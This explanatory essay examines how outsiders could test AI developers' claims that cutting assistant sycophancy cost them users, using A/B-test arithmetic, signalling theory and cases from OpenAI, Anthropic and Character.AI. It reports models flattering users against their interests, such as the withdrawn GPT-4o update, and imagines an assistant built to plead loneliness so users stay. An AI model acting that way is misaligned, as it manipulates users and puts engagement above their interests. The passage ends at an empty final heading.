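# Checking whether an AI developer really lost users or usage by changing its assistant's personality

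## What developers claim to have given up, and who holds the figures

Developers of commercial AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, choose their assistants' manner as well as their abilities. They can train an assistant to be warmer or cooler, to praise more or disagree more, or to prolong a conversation or let it end. A change in any of these is a personality change. People may well return more often to an assistant that flatters them, so developers sometimes say or imply that they lost business by making one less flattering. Such a loss is an engagement cost, which is the usage, retention or revenue that a developer loses because of a choice, compared with what it would have had otherwise.

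In August 2025, the interviewer Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to name a decision that was best for the world but not best for winning. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), he answered that OpenAI could do many things that "would grow faster, that would get more time in ChatGPT", and that it does not do them. He may be right, but testing the claim would mean comparing ChatGPT as it is with a version that had those things added. Only OpenAI could run that comparison or see the results.

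### The measures, and the experiment that ties them to a cause

Companies track the use of a product with a few standard measures. Suppose a chat app called Parley has 1 million users in March. On 10 March, 300,000 people open it. That is Parley's number of daily active users (DAU) for the day, and someone who opens the app six times counts once. Those people spend an average of 12 minutes each in the app that day, a measure called time spent. In April, 800,000 of the March users come back. Parley's monthly retention, the share of users who return the following month, is 80%, and its monthly churn, the share who stop using it, is 20%. Companies also measure retention over a day or a week, so a retention figure is hard to interpret without its period.

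Parley's makers now want to know how a less flattering assistant would affect these numbers. They run an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares what they do. If they instead switched everyone over and compared April with March, the result would also reflect school holidays, advertising and rivals' launches. They leave 10,000 users on the old version and move another 10,000 to the new one. A month later, 8,000 of the first group have come back, compared with 7,800 of the second, a gap of 2 percentage points. The makers can attribute this gap to the change because they assigned users at random, and chance would rarely produce a gap above about 1.2 points in groups of this size. Across all 1 million users, a 2-point drop would mean 20,000 fewer people coming back.

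Parley's total could still rise that month if enough newcomers signed up. Anyone who saw only the total would then see growth and wouldn't know about the 20,000.

Time spent can also fall without a drop in retention. The less flattering version might cut time spent from 12 minutes to 10 and leave retention at 80%, because people got what they came for sooner. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, a post about advertising, makes a similar point, that the most useful conversation may be a short one. A developer that reports "lower engagement" after such a change may therefore have lost usage time without losing any users.

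### Four claims

Public claims of an engagement cost come in three kinds: the developer removed a trait, declined to build a feature, or turned users away.

The best-known case of a developer removing a trait is OpenAI's effort to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o and several others. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts that OpenAI had written to provoke them. It added that "reducing sycophancy can come with reductions in user satisfaction". This is a weak admission of loss. The sentence begins with "at times", concerns satisfaction rather than use, and goes on to mention "other measurable gains" from the new model, so a reader could fairly take it to mean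 that OpenAI had lost nothing.

In his interview with Abram, as transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman described users who pleaded for the old manner back, some of whom had never had anyone in their lives support them. That is probably true, but people who dislike a change may still keep using the product. More than a year later, OpenAI was still describing the change in terms of the model's behaviour. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026, reports the company's statement that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, but gives no figure for the effect on usage.

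Altman's "would grow faster" remark is about features that were never built. When Abram pressed him for an example, he said, "we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet." 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* timed the pause before that answer at five seconds. The article appeared in October 2025, a week after Altman had announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica. Text erotica is not an avatar, so he had not strictly gone back on his word, and "yet" had left open the possibility of adding one later. TechRadar's *‘You will not see us do that’* quotes firmer remarks, in which he predicted that other companies would build "Japanese anime sex bots" because they think they have found something that works.

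Of the four claims, only Altman's asserts a loss outright. He said that the omitted features would have raised growth, but he gave no number. He explained the restraint by OpenAI's "long term incentive" to stay aligned with its users. On that account, the restraint is closer to an investment than a sacrifice, because OpenAI gives up growth now and expects to do better later.

Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of advertising is also a decision not to build something. The company mainly gives up revenue. It earns its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, and it calls this "a choice with tradeoffs" without estimating their size. The pledge is not a personality change, but Anthropic connects the two, arguing that advertising would reward it for how much time people spend with Claude and how often they return. Some users may prefer an assistant without advertisements, and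 their subscriptions would then make up part of the lost revenue. Anthropic says it may revisit the decision and promises to explain why if it does.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. "We do not take this step of removing open-ended Character chat lightly," the company said in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, called the ban "a bold step forward" in eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, but said in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* that "this wasn't a very hard decision". The first remark suggests that the company gave up a lot, while the second suggests that it gave up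 little or that the alternative was worse. The alternative did look bad, since Nolan lists several lawsuits, one of them over a teenager's suicide, and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven companies.

*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that Anand put the platform at about 20 million monthly users, with less than 10% giving their age as under 18. The ban would therefore affect fewer than 2 million declared minors, but the number of users the company would lose could differ. Some teenagers will have given a false age, and others may have stayed for the videos and stories that remained open to them. The company could not have measured a loss on the day of the announcement, since the ban had not begun, but it could have published a forecast, and Nolan's report of the announcement does not include one.

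Of the four claims, only Altman's is that there was a loss, and he gives no measurement of it. OpenAI's launch post, Anthropic and Character.AI only imply that there was something to lose.

### How OpenAI reviews an update, and what the review leaves behind

The figures that would settle such a claim come from ordinary product work. OpenAI described how it did that work in spring 2025 in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025 after it withdrew a GPT-4o update for excessive flattery.

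OpenAI's staff often test many small adjustments to the training separately and then combine them into one candidate model. A usage figure for that model reflects all the adjustments together, so it can't by itself support a later claim that reducing flattery lowered usage.

In offline evaluations, staff then run the candidate on fixed sets of prompts and score its answers for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers also spend hours talking with it to catch problems the scores don't show, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mainly test whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but they also cover the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad enough safety result can block a launch. Testers inside and outside the company also attack the most capable models, which is known as red teaming.

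If the candidate model still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of real users in an A/B test. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns". A drop in engagement would show up in the usage patterns, but OpenAI does not say whether these include retention, how many users take part or how long a test lasts. A one-week test would miss users who leave in the second month. OpenAI then has to weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. In April 2025, it gave more weight to trial users' approval than to the doubts of some expert testers.

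OpenAI did not list the documents these steps produce, so the middle column below shows those a company would normally have on file after steps like these.

| Step | Likely records inside the company | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores for every candidate model | Selected scores in launch posts and system cards |
| Expert testing | Testers' notes and warnings | A summary, if the company writes one afterwards |
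| Safety evaluations | Test results and red-team reports | System cards, for big launches |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage for each group | Occasional results on behaviour |
| Launch decision | Reasons for the choice, and data on rejected candidates | Release notes |
| Monitoring after launch | Daily usage and feedback | Occasional totals for all users |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on testing published alongside the model, shows how close an outsider can get to the missing figure for lost users or usage. It gives offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the model that succeeded it in everyday chat. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users.

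OpenAI had thus tested the old and new models on real users at the same time, and three months earlier it had said that it looks at usage patterns in such tests. It very probably has data comparing how much the two groups used ChatGPT. The card's section on sycophancy reports how the models behaved, but not usage or retention. The full comparison would be far better evidence than anything now public, although it would not separate the effect of the loss of flattery from the effects of everything else new in GPT-5, including faster answers and better code.

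Release notes are even weaker evidence. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its notes had said too little about what was different. It promised fuller notes, and also promised to block launches over a model's behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If it has since blocked a model that users liked, its records of that decision would include the model's usage figures and the reason for rejecting it. Few records would better show how much engagement a developer gave up, but the promise doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing them.

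Outsiders can check the other half of the claim, the change in the assistant itself, fairly well. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT running GPT-5 flattered less and disagreed more than it did running GPT-4o, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. When the auditors tested GPT-5 through the programming interface in August, undesirable behaviours outnumbered desirable ones by roughly ten to one, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed. A model can evidently change a great deal under one name, so it is hard to link a change in usage to a change in personality. Character.AI's ban is easier to date because Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives the day it took effect in a public guide to the app.

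Users' reactions are also visible. Platformer reported a large backlash when OpenAI cut off GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5, and OpenAI soon reversed some of the changes. The reversal shows that the company took the complaints seriously, but not how many people left.

For the rest, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own statements. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode, for example, quotes OpenAI's blog to explain what went wrong in training. The public usage numbers are totals. OpenAI mentioned 500 million weekly users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the withdrawn update in spring 2025, and by October 2026 Digital Trends was citing more than 900 million. ChatGPT grew while OpenAI was making it less flattering, but the totals don't show whether it would have grown faster otherwise, which is the same problem as with Parley's missing 20,000.

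## Why a cost nobody can see proves little

An outsider who has only usage totals must decide how far to trust a developer that says it gave up growth. The claim matters mostly for what it implies about motives. A company that really did lose users to make its assistant more honest might put users first again when more is at stake. Economists call this kind of sacrifice a costly signal. It is good evidence of motive because someone with other motives would not accept the loss, but only if the audience can see that loss.

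### Degrees and wasteful advertising

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can't tell, when hiring, how good a worker will be. He used the word "signal" only for observable traits that people can alter, such as education, and not for those they can't, such as age. In his main example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to an employer, and workers in another are each worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a worker in the first group y, in money and effort, and a worker in the second y/2. The education doesn't make anyone more productive.

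Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A worker who meets the requirement earns 1 more. The less productive workers won't meet it if their cost, y*, is above 1, and the more productive ones will if their cost, y*/2, is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though nobody learned anything useful. Everyone would meet a requirement of 0.8, and nobody would meet one of 2.5.

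Employers can use education to identify better workers only if it costs those workers less than it costs others. Spence also found cases where employers demand a qualification and everyone gets it, so employers can't use it to tell applicants apart.

Milgrom and Roberts (1984) applied signalling to advertising, in a paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1986. They modelled a new product whose quality buyers can't judge before they use it. Its maker can signal quality through the opening price and through advertising that contains no direct information. Repeat purchases are crucial in their model. For example, suppose a launch campaign costs $5 million and persuades people to spend $4 million trying the product, and they spend another $3 million only if it is good. The maker of a good product comes out $2 million ahead and the maker of a bad one loses $1 million, so buyers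 can reasonably take the campaign as a sign of quality.

Linnemer (2008) likens this kind of advertising to burning money in public. The burning has to be public because a company that burned money in private would persuade nobody.

### The condition for an engagement cost

The makers of Parley, the imaginary chat app, are again thinking of making their assistant less flattering. They might be safety-motivated, meaning they would value the change even if nobody heard about it, or brand-motivated, meaning they want only the reputation. Let c be the loss from reduced engagement after the change. Let b be the benefit of being believed, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. Let v be the private value that a safety-motivated firm puts on the change itself.

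If people believe the firm, a brand-motivated firm gains b − c from the change, so it won't make the change when b is less than c. A safety-motivated firm gains b + v − c, so it will go ahead when c is less than b + v. The change separates the two kinds of firm when both conditions hold:

b < c < b + v

This is Spence's result in another form. The change costs a brand-motivated firm c but a safety-motivated firm only c − v, just as education costs better workers less.

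Suppose b is $4 million and v is $3 million. Then only a safety-motivated firm would accept a cost between $4 million and $7 million. At $5 million, it would come out $2 million ahead, while a brand-motivated firm would lose $1 million. At $2 million, both would make the change, so even a perfectly audited loss of that size wouldn't show which kind of firm Parley is. The loss has to be larger than the value of the reputation, and the firm must have been able to avoid it, which rules out costs imposed by law.

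All of this assumes that the audience can observe c. If it can't, a brand-motivated firm can announce a painful sacrifice without making one. The firm may still have to make some real change, because outsiders can test whether Parley flatters less, but it can pick a change that drives nobody away. If people believe the announcement, the firm gains its $4 million and loses nothing. The announcement is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check.

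Sensible readers will discount claims that can't be checked, and this hurts honest firms too. If nobody believes any claim of sacrifice, a firm gets no credit for making a real one. A safety-motivated firm that privately values the change at $3 million would then drop it if it cost $5 million. It would still go ahead at a cost of $2 million, but without any credit. Secrecy can therefore prevent real sacrifices as well as hide the fact that others were invented, and a reader who rejects an unproven claim hasn't shown that the developer gave up nothing.

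The restraint may also be an investment, as Altman's "long term incentive" suggests. A purely commercial developer would accept an early loss that it expected to recover, just as the maker of a good product pays for a launch campaign. Outsiders who saw that loss could infer that the developer was confident in its product, but not that it was willing to end up poorer.

### How far a claim should move a reader

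Real signals rarely separate firms perfectly, so a better question is how much a piece of evidence should change a reader's mind. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

Imagine 100 developers, of which 30 are safety-motivated. Before hearing anything, a reader should give any one of them a probability of 0.30 of being safety-motivated. This is the prior. Now suppose that 90% of the safety-motivated developers say they gave up engagement, and that 70% of the others say so too, since it costs them nothing. That makes 27 safety-motivated developers and 49 others, and the probability for a developer that makes the claim is

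27 / (27 + 49) ≈ 0.36

The claim has moved the reader by 6 percentage points.

Suppose instead that an outsider has verified a substantial cost, and that 60% of safety-motivated developers would bear one that large, compared with 10% of the others. This leaves 18 safety-motivated developers and 7 others:

18 / (18 + 7) = 0.72

A verified loss of users or usage is much stronger evidence than a bare claim of one, even though fewer safety-motivated developers can show it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely safety-motivated developers are than others to provide it. They are only about 1.3 times as likely to make the bare claim, but six times as likely to have had the loss.

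The result depends mostly on the 10% figure, which holds only if the loss is larger than the benefit of being believed. If 30% of brand-motivated developers would also have accepted the loss, the probability would be only 0.46. A more suspicious reader who started at 0.10 would reach about 0.13 after hearing only the claim and 0.40 after the loss was verified.

Hearing the claim again in another interview should barely change these numbers, because a chief executive who has made it once will probably repeat it whether or not it is true.

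### Whether silence counts against a developer

A reader might reply that developers with proof would publish it. Economists call this argument unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It applies to evidence that a firm can withhold but can't fake.

Suppose four developers made similar personality changes and lost 0, 1, 2 and 3 percentage points of monthly retention, and each wants credit for its sacrifice. If all four stay silent, the audience can only assume that each lost the average, 1.5 points. The developers that lost 2 and 3 points get more credit by publishing their losses, so they do. The audience then assumes that the remaining two lost 0.5 points on average, so the developer that lost 1 point publishes as well. Only the developer that lost nothing stays silent, and the audience can infer from its silence that it lost nothing.

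Under the unravelling argument, developers' silence about retention is damning only if disclosure is little burden to them, the evidence exists and the audience knows it exists. The claims about AI assistants meet these conditions to varying degrees.

Disclosure probably has real drawbacks for a developer. Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, and a figure that impresses people worried about flattery may alarm investors. Suppose publishing harms each of the four developers as much as losing credit for 1.2 points. The one that lost 3 points still publishes and is left with credit for 1.8. The one that lost 2 would be left with 0.8, so it stays silent about a real sacrifice and gets credit for 1 point, the average loss among the three silent developers.

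Some claims also lack evidence. OpenAI probably has usage data from its GPT-5 tests, but it can't have any for an avatar it never built.

Readers would not have noticed that the GPT-5 usage results are missing if OpenAI had not described how it tests its models. When a developer has never described its testing, readers can't tell whether it is withholding anything.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much a developer's silence should count against it. Of the developers that made the bare claim, 27 were motivated by safety and 49 were not. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second would publish proof, the probability that a silent developer was motivated by safety falls from 0.36 to 0.31, which nearly cancels the effect of its claim. If unravelling worked well and the shares were 80% and 10%, the probability would fall to 0.11. The smaller drop is probably closer to the truth, because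 developers rarely publish retention results. Silence about GPT-5 deserves somewhat more weight than silence about the avatar.

### CSET on costly signals and the delayed Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied the theory to AI. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to follow through. The definition fits promises better than it fits Spence's workers, who pay for their education whatever they do next.

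The four mechanisms in the brief are the ones Quek (2020) set out for relations between states in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Quek sorted them by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The last column below applies each mechanism to AI assistants.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | A possible case for an assistant |
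|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Embarrassment if a developer drops a pledge not to carry advertising |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Investment in testing facilities | Money spent on age checks before a ban on minors |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | Subscriptions lost each month after a personality change |
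| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset the cost later | Investment in more interpretable models | Early losses that a reputation for honesty later makes up |

An engagement cost is mostly an installment cost, because users drift away over months. Quek points out that senders may not pay all the installments. A developer that loses too many users can restore the assistant's old personality, as OpenAI partly did after the complaints about GPT-5. Good evidence of losses in one quarter would therefore do little to show that the developer kept accepting them.

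Small costs may not persuade anyone either. In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, though reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments were about signals between states and measured what people believed, which can differ from what they should believe.

The brief's main example of a costly signal from a company was Anthropic holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes CSET crediting Anthropic with avoiding "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. CSET classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue, and said the motive was to promote industry norms rather than to recoup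 the loss through a larger market share.

The release dates are easy to check. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Claude in March 2023, as NDTV reports. The rest of the account comes largely from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed its first Claude by "roughly six months" because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. In February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He may well be right, given ChatGPT's success. But outsiders don't know how good the 2022 model was, whether it would have caught on, or how much it would have earned.

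CSET's statement about the motive is harder to accept. The delay was supposed to be evidence of Anthropic's motive, so an analyst can't assume that motive to show that the delay was a sacrifice. A company concerned about its brand might also hold back a chatbot whose safety it doubted, to avoid an embarrassing launch. The delay is better evidence than a bare claim because Anthropic did release later than OpenAI, but outsiders haven't seen what Anthropic lost by waiting.

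Publicity might also make up for what a company loses through restraint. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes announced restraint as a routine of "scare, hype, release" that goes back to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. If so, b is large, and firms motivated by their brand would gladly accept the loss. Marcus is interpreting the companies' behaviour and doesn't measure what they gained, but he is right that restraint can be good marketing.

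Developers care how others judge their signals. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET brief, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Futurism, citing a New York Times report based on an email, says Altman reprimanded her and told her the brief put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation.

CSET also discussed the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers received it well, but CSET judged that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

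### Reputation and staff who know the truth

The best reply to all this is that lying about a sacrifice may hurt a developer later, even if nobody has verified the claim. Fear of that could keep most of its claims honest.

Spence would have had some sympathy with this reply. He limited his theory to senders who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and he wrote that signalling costs substitute for that reputation. He gave his own essay as an example, since readers who expected him to keep publishing would have reason to trust his description of it, because he would want them to believe the next one. AI developers release models every few months and make claims about each one, so they resemble a regular author more than a job applicant.

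Whether concern for its reputation deters a developer from making a false claim depends on the chance of exposure, p, and the loss from exposure, L. A false claim pays only when the benefit, b, is greater than p × L. If b is $4 million and L is $40 million, the developer should not make the claim if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 10%. If nobody could ever show the claim to be false, p is zero and the size of L doesn't matter.

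Employees raise p because some of them run the A/B tests and others see the results when the company decides whether to release a model. If the chief executive then describes a loss that those results don't show, they can object, talk to a journalist or leave. Employees who leave can do serious harm by starting a competitor, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. A developer competing for researchers who care about safety also has reason not to let them catch it lying.

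But employees can only contradict a claim about something the company measured, and nobody at OpenAI knows how many users an avatar would have attracted. Speaking up can also be risky. According to The Decoder, relaying a report in The New Yorker, Altman allegedly tried to turn other directors against Toner after their dispute over the brief. He reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. An engineer would have less protection than Toner, who was a director with a public position.

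Companies sometimes break public promises despite the risk to their reputation. When Anthropic amended a core safety principle in February 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said it was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Anthropic presumably expected criticism and went ahead anyway. The amendment alone can't prove her charge about Anthropic's motive, but critics could at least compare the new principle with the old one, which they couldn't do with a private retention figure.

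These checks still help, especially with specific claims. Suppose a developer says that cutting flattery lowered monthly retention among free users by 2 points. Any employee who has seen the test results can tell whether that is true, and liability for false statements makes inventing the figure riskier. If these risks cut the share of brand-motivated developers willing to make the claim from 70% to 40%, the probability in the earlier example would rise to 0.49 instead of 0.36, even without outside verification. The checks don't make a remark that some unbuilt feature "would grow faster" more credible, because no employee has a number that could contradict it.

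## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim "We gave up growth to make our assistant more honest" is too vague to check, even for an employee with access to every test result. The loss could be in users, minutes or money, it could have lasted a week or a year, and it could be relative to any other version of the assistant, real or hypothetical. To make the claim testable, the developer has to name a metric, the users it covers, a period, and the baseline used to measure the loss. To draw conclusions about motive, readers also need to know whether the developer had a choice.

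The developer should settle all this before looking at the data. Suppose Parley's makers introduce a change that has no effect, then check 20 unrelated measures of usage. If chance alone makes one measure in 40 seem to fall, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one fall that they could call a sacrifice.

### Which metric and which users

Measures of usage can move in opposite directions. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos to maximise clicks alone and began to count viewing time too. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. A claim that YouTube's "engagement fell" would therefore have been true or false depending on whether it meant clicks or retention.

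The metric should also be one the developer cares about. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it added. By that standard, losing minutes of use isn't much of a sacrifice, so Altman's claim about features left out of ChatGPT depends on the growth he said those features would bring.

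*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that clicks per active user can rise for a while even as total engagement falls, because the average leaves out people who have stopped using the product. Suppose 10,000 people have Parley's old version, and on a typical day 3,000 of them use it for 12 minutes each. Another 10,000 have the new version, and 2,700 of them use it for 13 minutes each. Time per active user is 8% higher on the new version, but the number of daily active users is 10% lower, and total time is 35,100 minutes instead of 36,000. The average may have risen only because the people who left were light users. To detect such a loss, Parley's makers should count everyone they assigned to each version, including those who never came back.

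An overall retention figure can also mislead if different kinds of users react differently. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a product change that raises retention in an A/B test but permanently shrinks the user base. A brisker Parley might have this effect if casual users liked it and devoted users missed the warmth. Suppose each test group has 5,000 casual and 5,000 devoted users, and the change raises casual users' monthly retention from 50% to 56% but lowers devoted users' from 95% to 92%. After one month, 7,400 people remain on the new version and 7,250 on the old one, so the change looks like a success. If those rates hold for a year, about 1,840 people remain on the new version and 2,700 on the old, because nearly all the casual users have left both groups and the new version's extra monthly loss of devoted users has compounded.

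A personality change may reach only some users. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, an update on 29 October 2026 made ChatGPT's answers shorter and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and for those who weren't logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers got the change only in the fallback model they use after reaching their message limit. If OpenAI reported one figure for all ChatGPT users, it would include people who mostly didn't get the change, and any loss would look smaller than it was among those who did.

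### Three baselines

Suppose Parley's makers are replacing a model that retains 80% of its users each month. They have trained two candidates with the same improved abilities, one as flattering as the current model and one less flattering. In an A/B test, the more flattering candidate retains 83% of its users and the less flattering one 81%. They release the less flattering one. They also believe they could have built a version purely for profit, which would have begged people to stay and messaged those who left. They guess it would have retained 86%.

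| Baseline | Monthly retention | Result of releasing the 81% model, per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 80% | 10,000 more people come back |
| Best-scoring rejected candidate | 83% | 20,000 fewer come back |
| Most profitable version the firm could have built | 86%, a guess | 50,000 fewer come back |

The same release shows a gain in users against one baseline and a loss against the other two. Parley's makers could tell investors that retention had improved and critics that they had given up 50,000 users, and their figures would support both statements.

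Comparing the release with the previous model shows whether the product is doing better than before, but it can't separate the effect of the personality change from the effects of other improvements, as with GPT-5. "Previous model" can also be ambiguous, because GPT-4o's personality changed with an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

When a developer claims to have sacrificed users or usage, the best baseline is usually the highest-scoring candidate it rejected, because it tested that candidate on real users and could have released it. OpenAI would have had such a candidate if it had withheld the April update, which it considered doing despite good A/B test results.

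The best score may partly be luck, though, especially if a firm tests many candidates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Suppose Parley's makers test 20 candidates on 10,000 users each, and all 20 candidates have a true retention rate of 80%. The best would still score about 80.7% on average, so if the makers released any of the others, they would appear to have sacrificed retention. Testing the top scorer again on new users would remove most of this error.

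Altman's unbuilt avatar belongs with the third baseline, the most profitable version the firm could have built. The size of the supposed loss then depends on how profitable a product the speaker imagines. But ignoring this baseline altogether would be unfair, because a developer that refuses even to build a manipulative assistant may well have better motives than one that builds it, tries it on thousands of people and then rejects it.

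### A manufactured baseline

A developer can also build an alternative just to reject it. Suppose Parley's makers train a variant that says it is lonely whenever someone tries to leave, and in tests it retains 90% of users. They never meant to release it, because they expected lawsuits and bad press. They then announce that they gave up 9 percentage points of retention, or 90,000 users per million, by choosing the model that retains 81%.

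The test may have been properly randomised and the figures may be accurate, but the 90% variant is an artificial baseline because the developer would not have released it anyway. A firm that cared only about its business would have released the flattering candidate that retained 83%, so the real loss was 2 percentage points.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to test versions they would never release. Sigerson and colleagues recount that Microsoft once deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant to see how people would react. Users put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The test helped show how much relevance mattered, but the degraded version would make no sense as a baseline for a claim about Bing's growth.

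The variant used as the baseline should be one the developer would have released if it had cared only about business. An auditor could look for evidence of this in the records of the developer's launch decisions. Without such evidence, readers should be more suspicious of the baseline when the claimed sacrifice is very large, because few firms have a lawful product ready to release that would keep far more users.

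### When a loss turns into a gain

The choice of period can change the answer as much as the choice of baseline. Imagine an assistant with 100 million weekly users whose developer makes it less flattering. The developer keeps a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months, and uses it to estimate how many users it would have had without the change. It finds that it has 1 million fewer users in each of the first 4 weeks and 0.5 million fewer in each of the next 8. In each of the remaining 40 weeks of the year, it has 0.4 million more. Counting one person who uses the assistant in one week as one user-week, the totals are:

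- first 12 weeks: −(4 × 1 million) − (8 × 0.5 million) = −8 million user-weeks
- next 40 weeks: 40 × 0.4 million = +16 million user-weeks
- whole year: +8 million user-weeks

The change shows a net loss after 12 weeks, breaks even at the end of week 32, and shows a net gain after a year, so whether a developer reports a sacrifice depends on when it stops counting. The early loss could still hurt a firm that had to raise money in the third month, but a developer that knew about the later gain couldn't fairly call the year a sacrifice.

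Companies have reported reversals like this in other products. Facebook ran a test for more than a year in which it sent people only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Sigerson and colleagues, citing a 2022 account by Meta's analysts, give the direction of the change but not its size.

A YouTube experiment ranked "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos lower. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some of the quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active.

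Google studied ad load, the amount of advertising it showed alongside search results. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured whether past advertising changes people's willingness to click. They gave one group of browsers different advertising, usually for about three months, while a control group kept the usual kind. Then they treated both groups identically, so any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what people had learned earlier.

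This method gives no result until the end, so the researchers also tracked the learning as it happened. Each day they gave the new advertising, for that day only, to a fresh sample of browsers that normally got the usual kind. They compared these browsers with the group that had been getting the new advertising all along. Both groups got the same kind of advertising that day, so the difference between them again reflected past experience.

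People who had seen better advertisements became more willing to click on them. The effects were strong on phones, and Google cut its mobile ad load by about 50% over two years. Showing fewer advertisements normally reduces revenue at first, but Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut helped both the business and users' experience. They worked in Google's Search Ads group and give no revenue figure, so outsiders have to take the business gain largely on trust, as they do with an AI developer's claimed loss.

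These examples show that a short-run loss can turn into a gain, but most short-run losses don't. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* largely agreed that effects rarely change direction, and that published research exaggerates how often they do because reversals make interesting papers. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95% of cases. Two months may be too short to catch a reversal as slow as Facebook's, but Microsoft also found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

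Losses can also grow over time. On social media, a change to the ranking of posts takes about a month to produce half its eventual effect on DAU. If an assistant's users reacted at that pace, and the effect levelled off along the kind of curve Google found for advertising, a change that eventually lowered DAU by 2% would lower it by about 0.6% after two weeks, 1% after a month and 1.75% after three months. Companies tend to end obviously bad experiments early, so they know less about the way large losses develop than about the way gains do.

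### The case that honesty has no lasting cost

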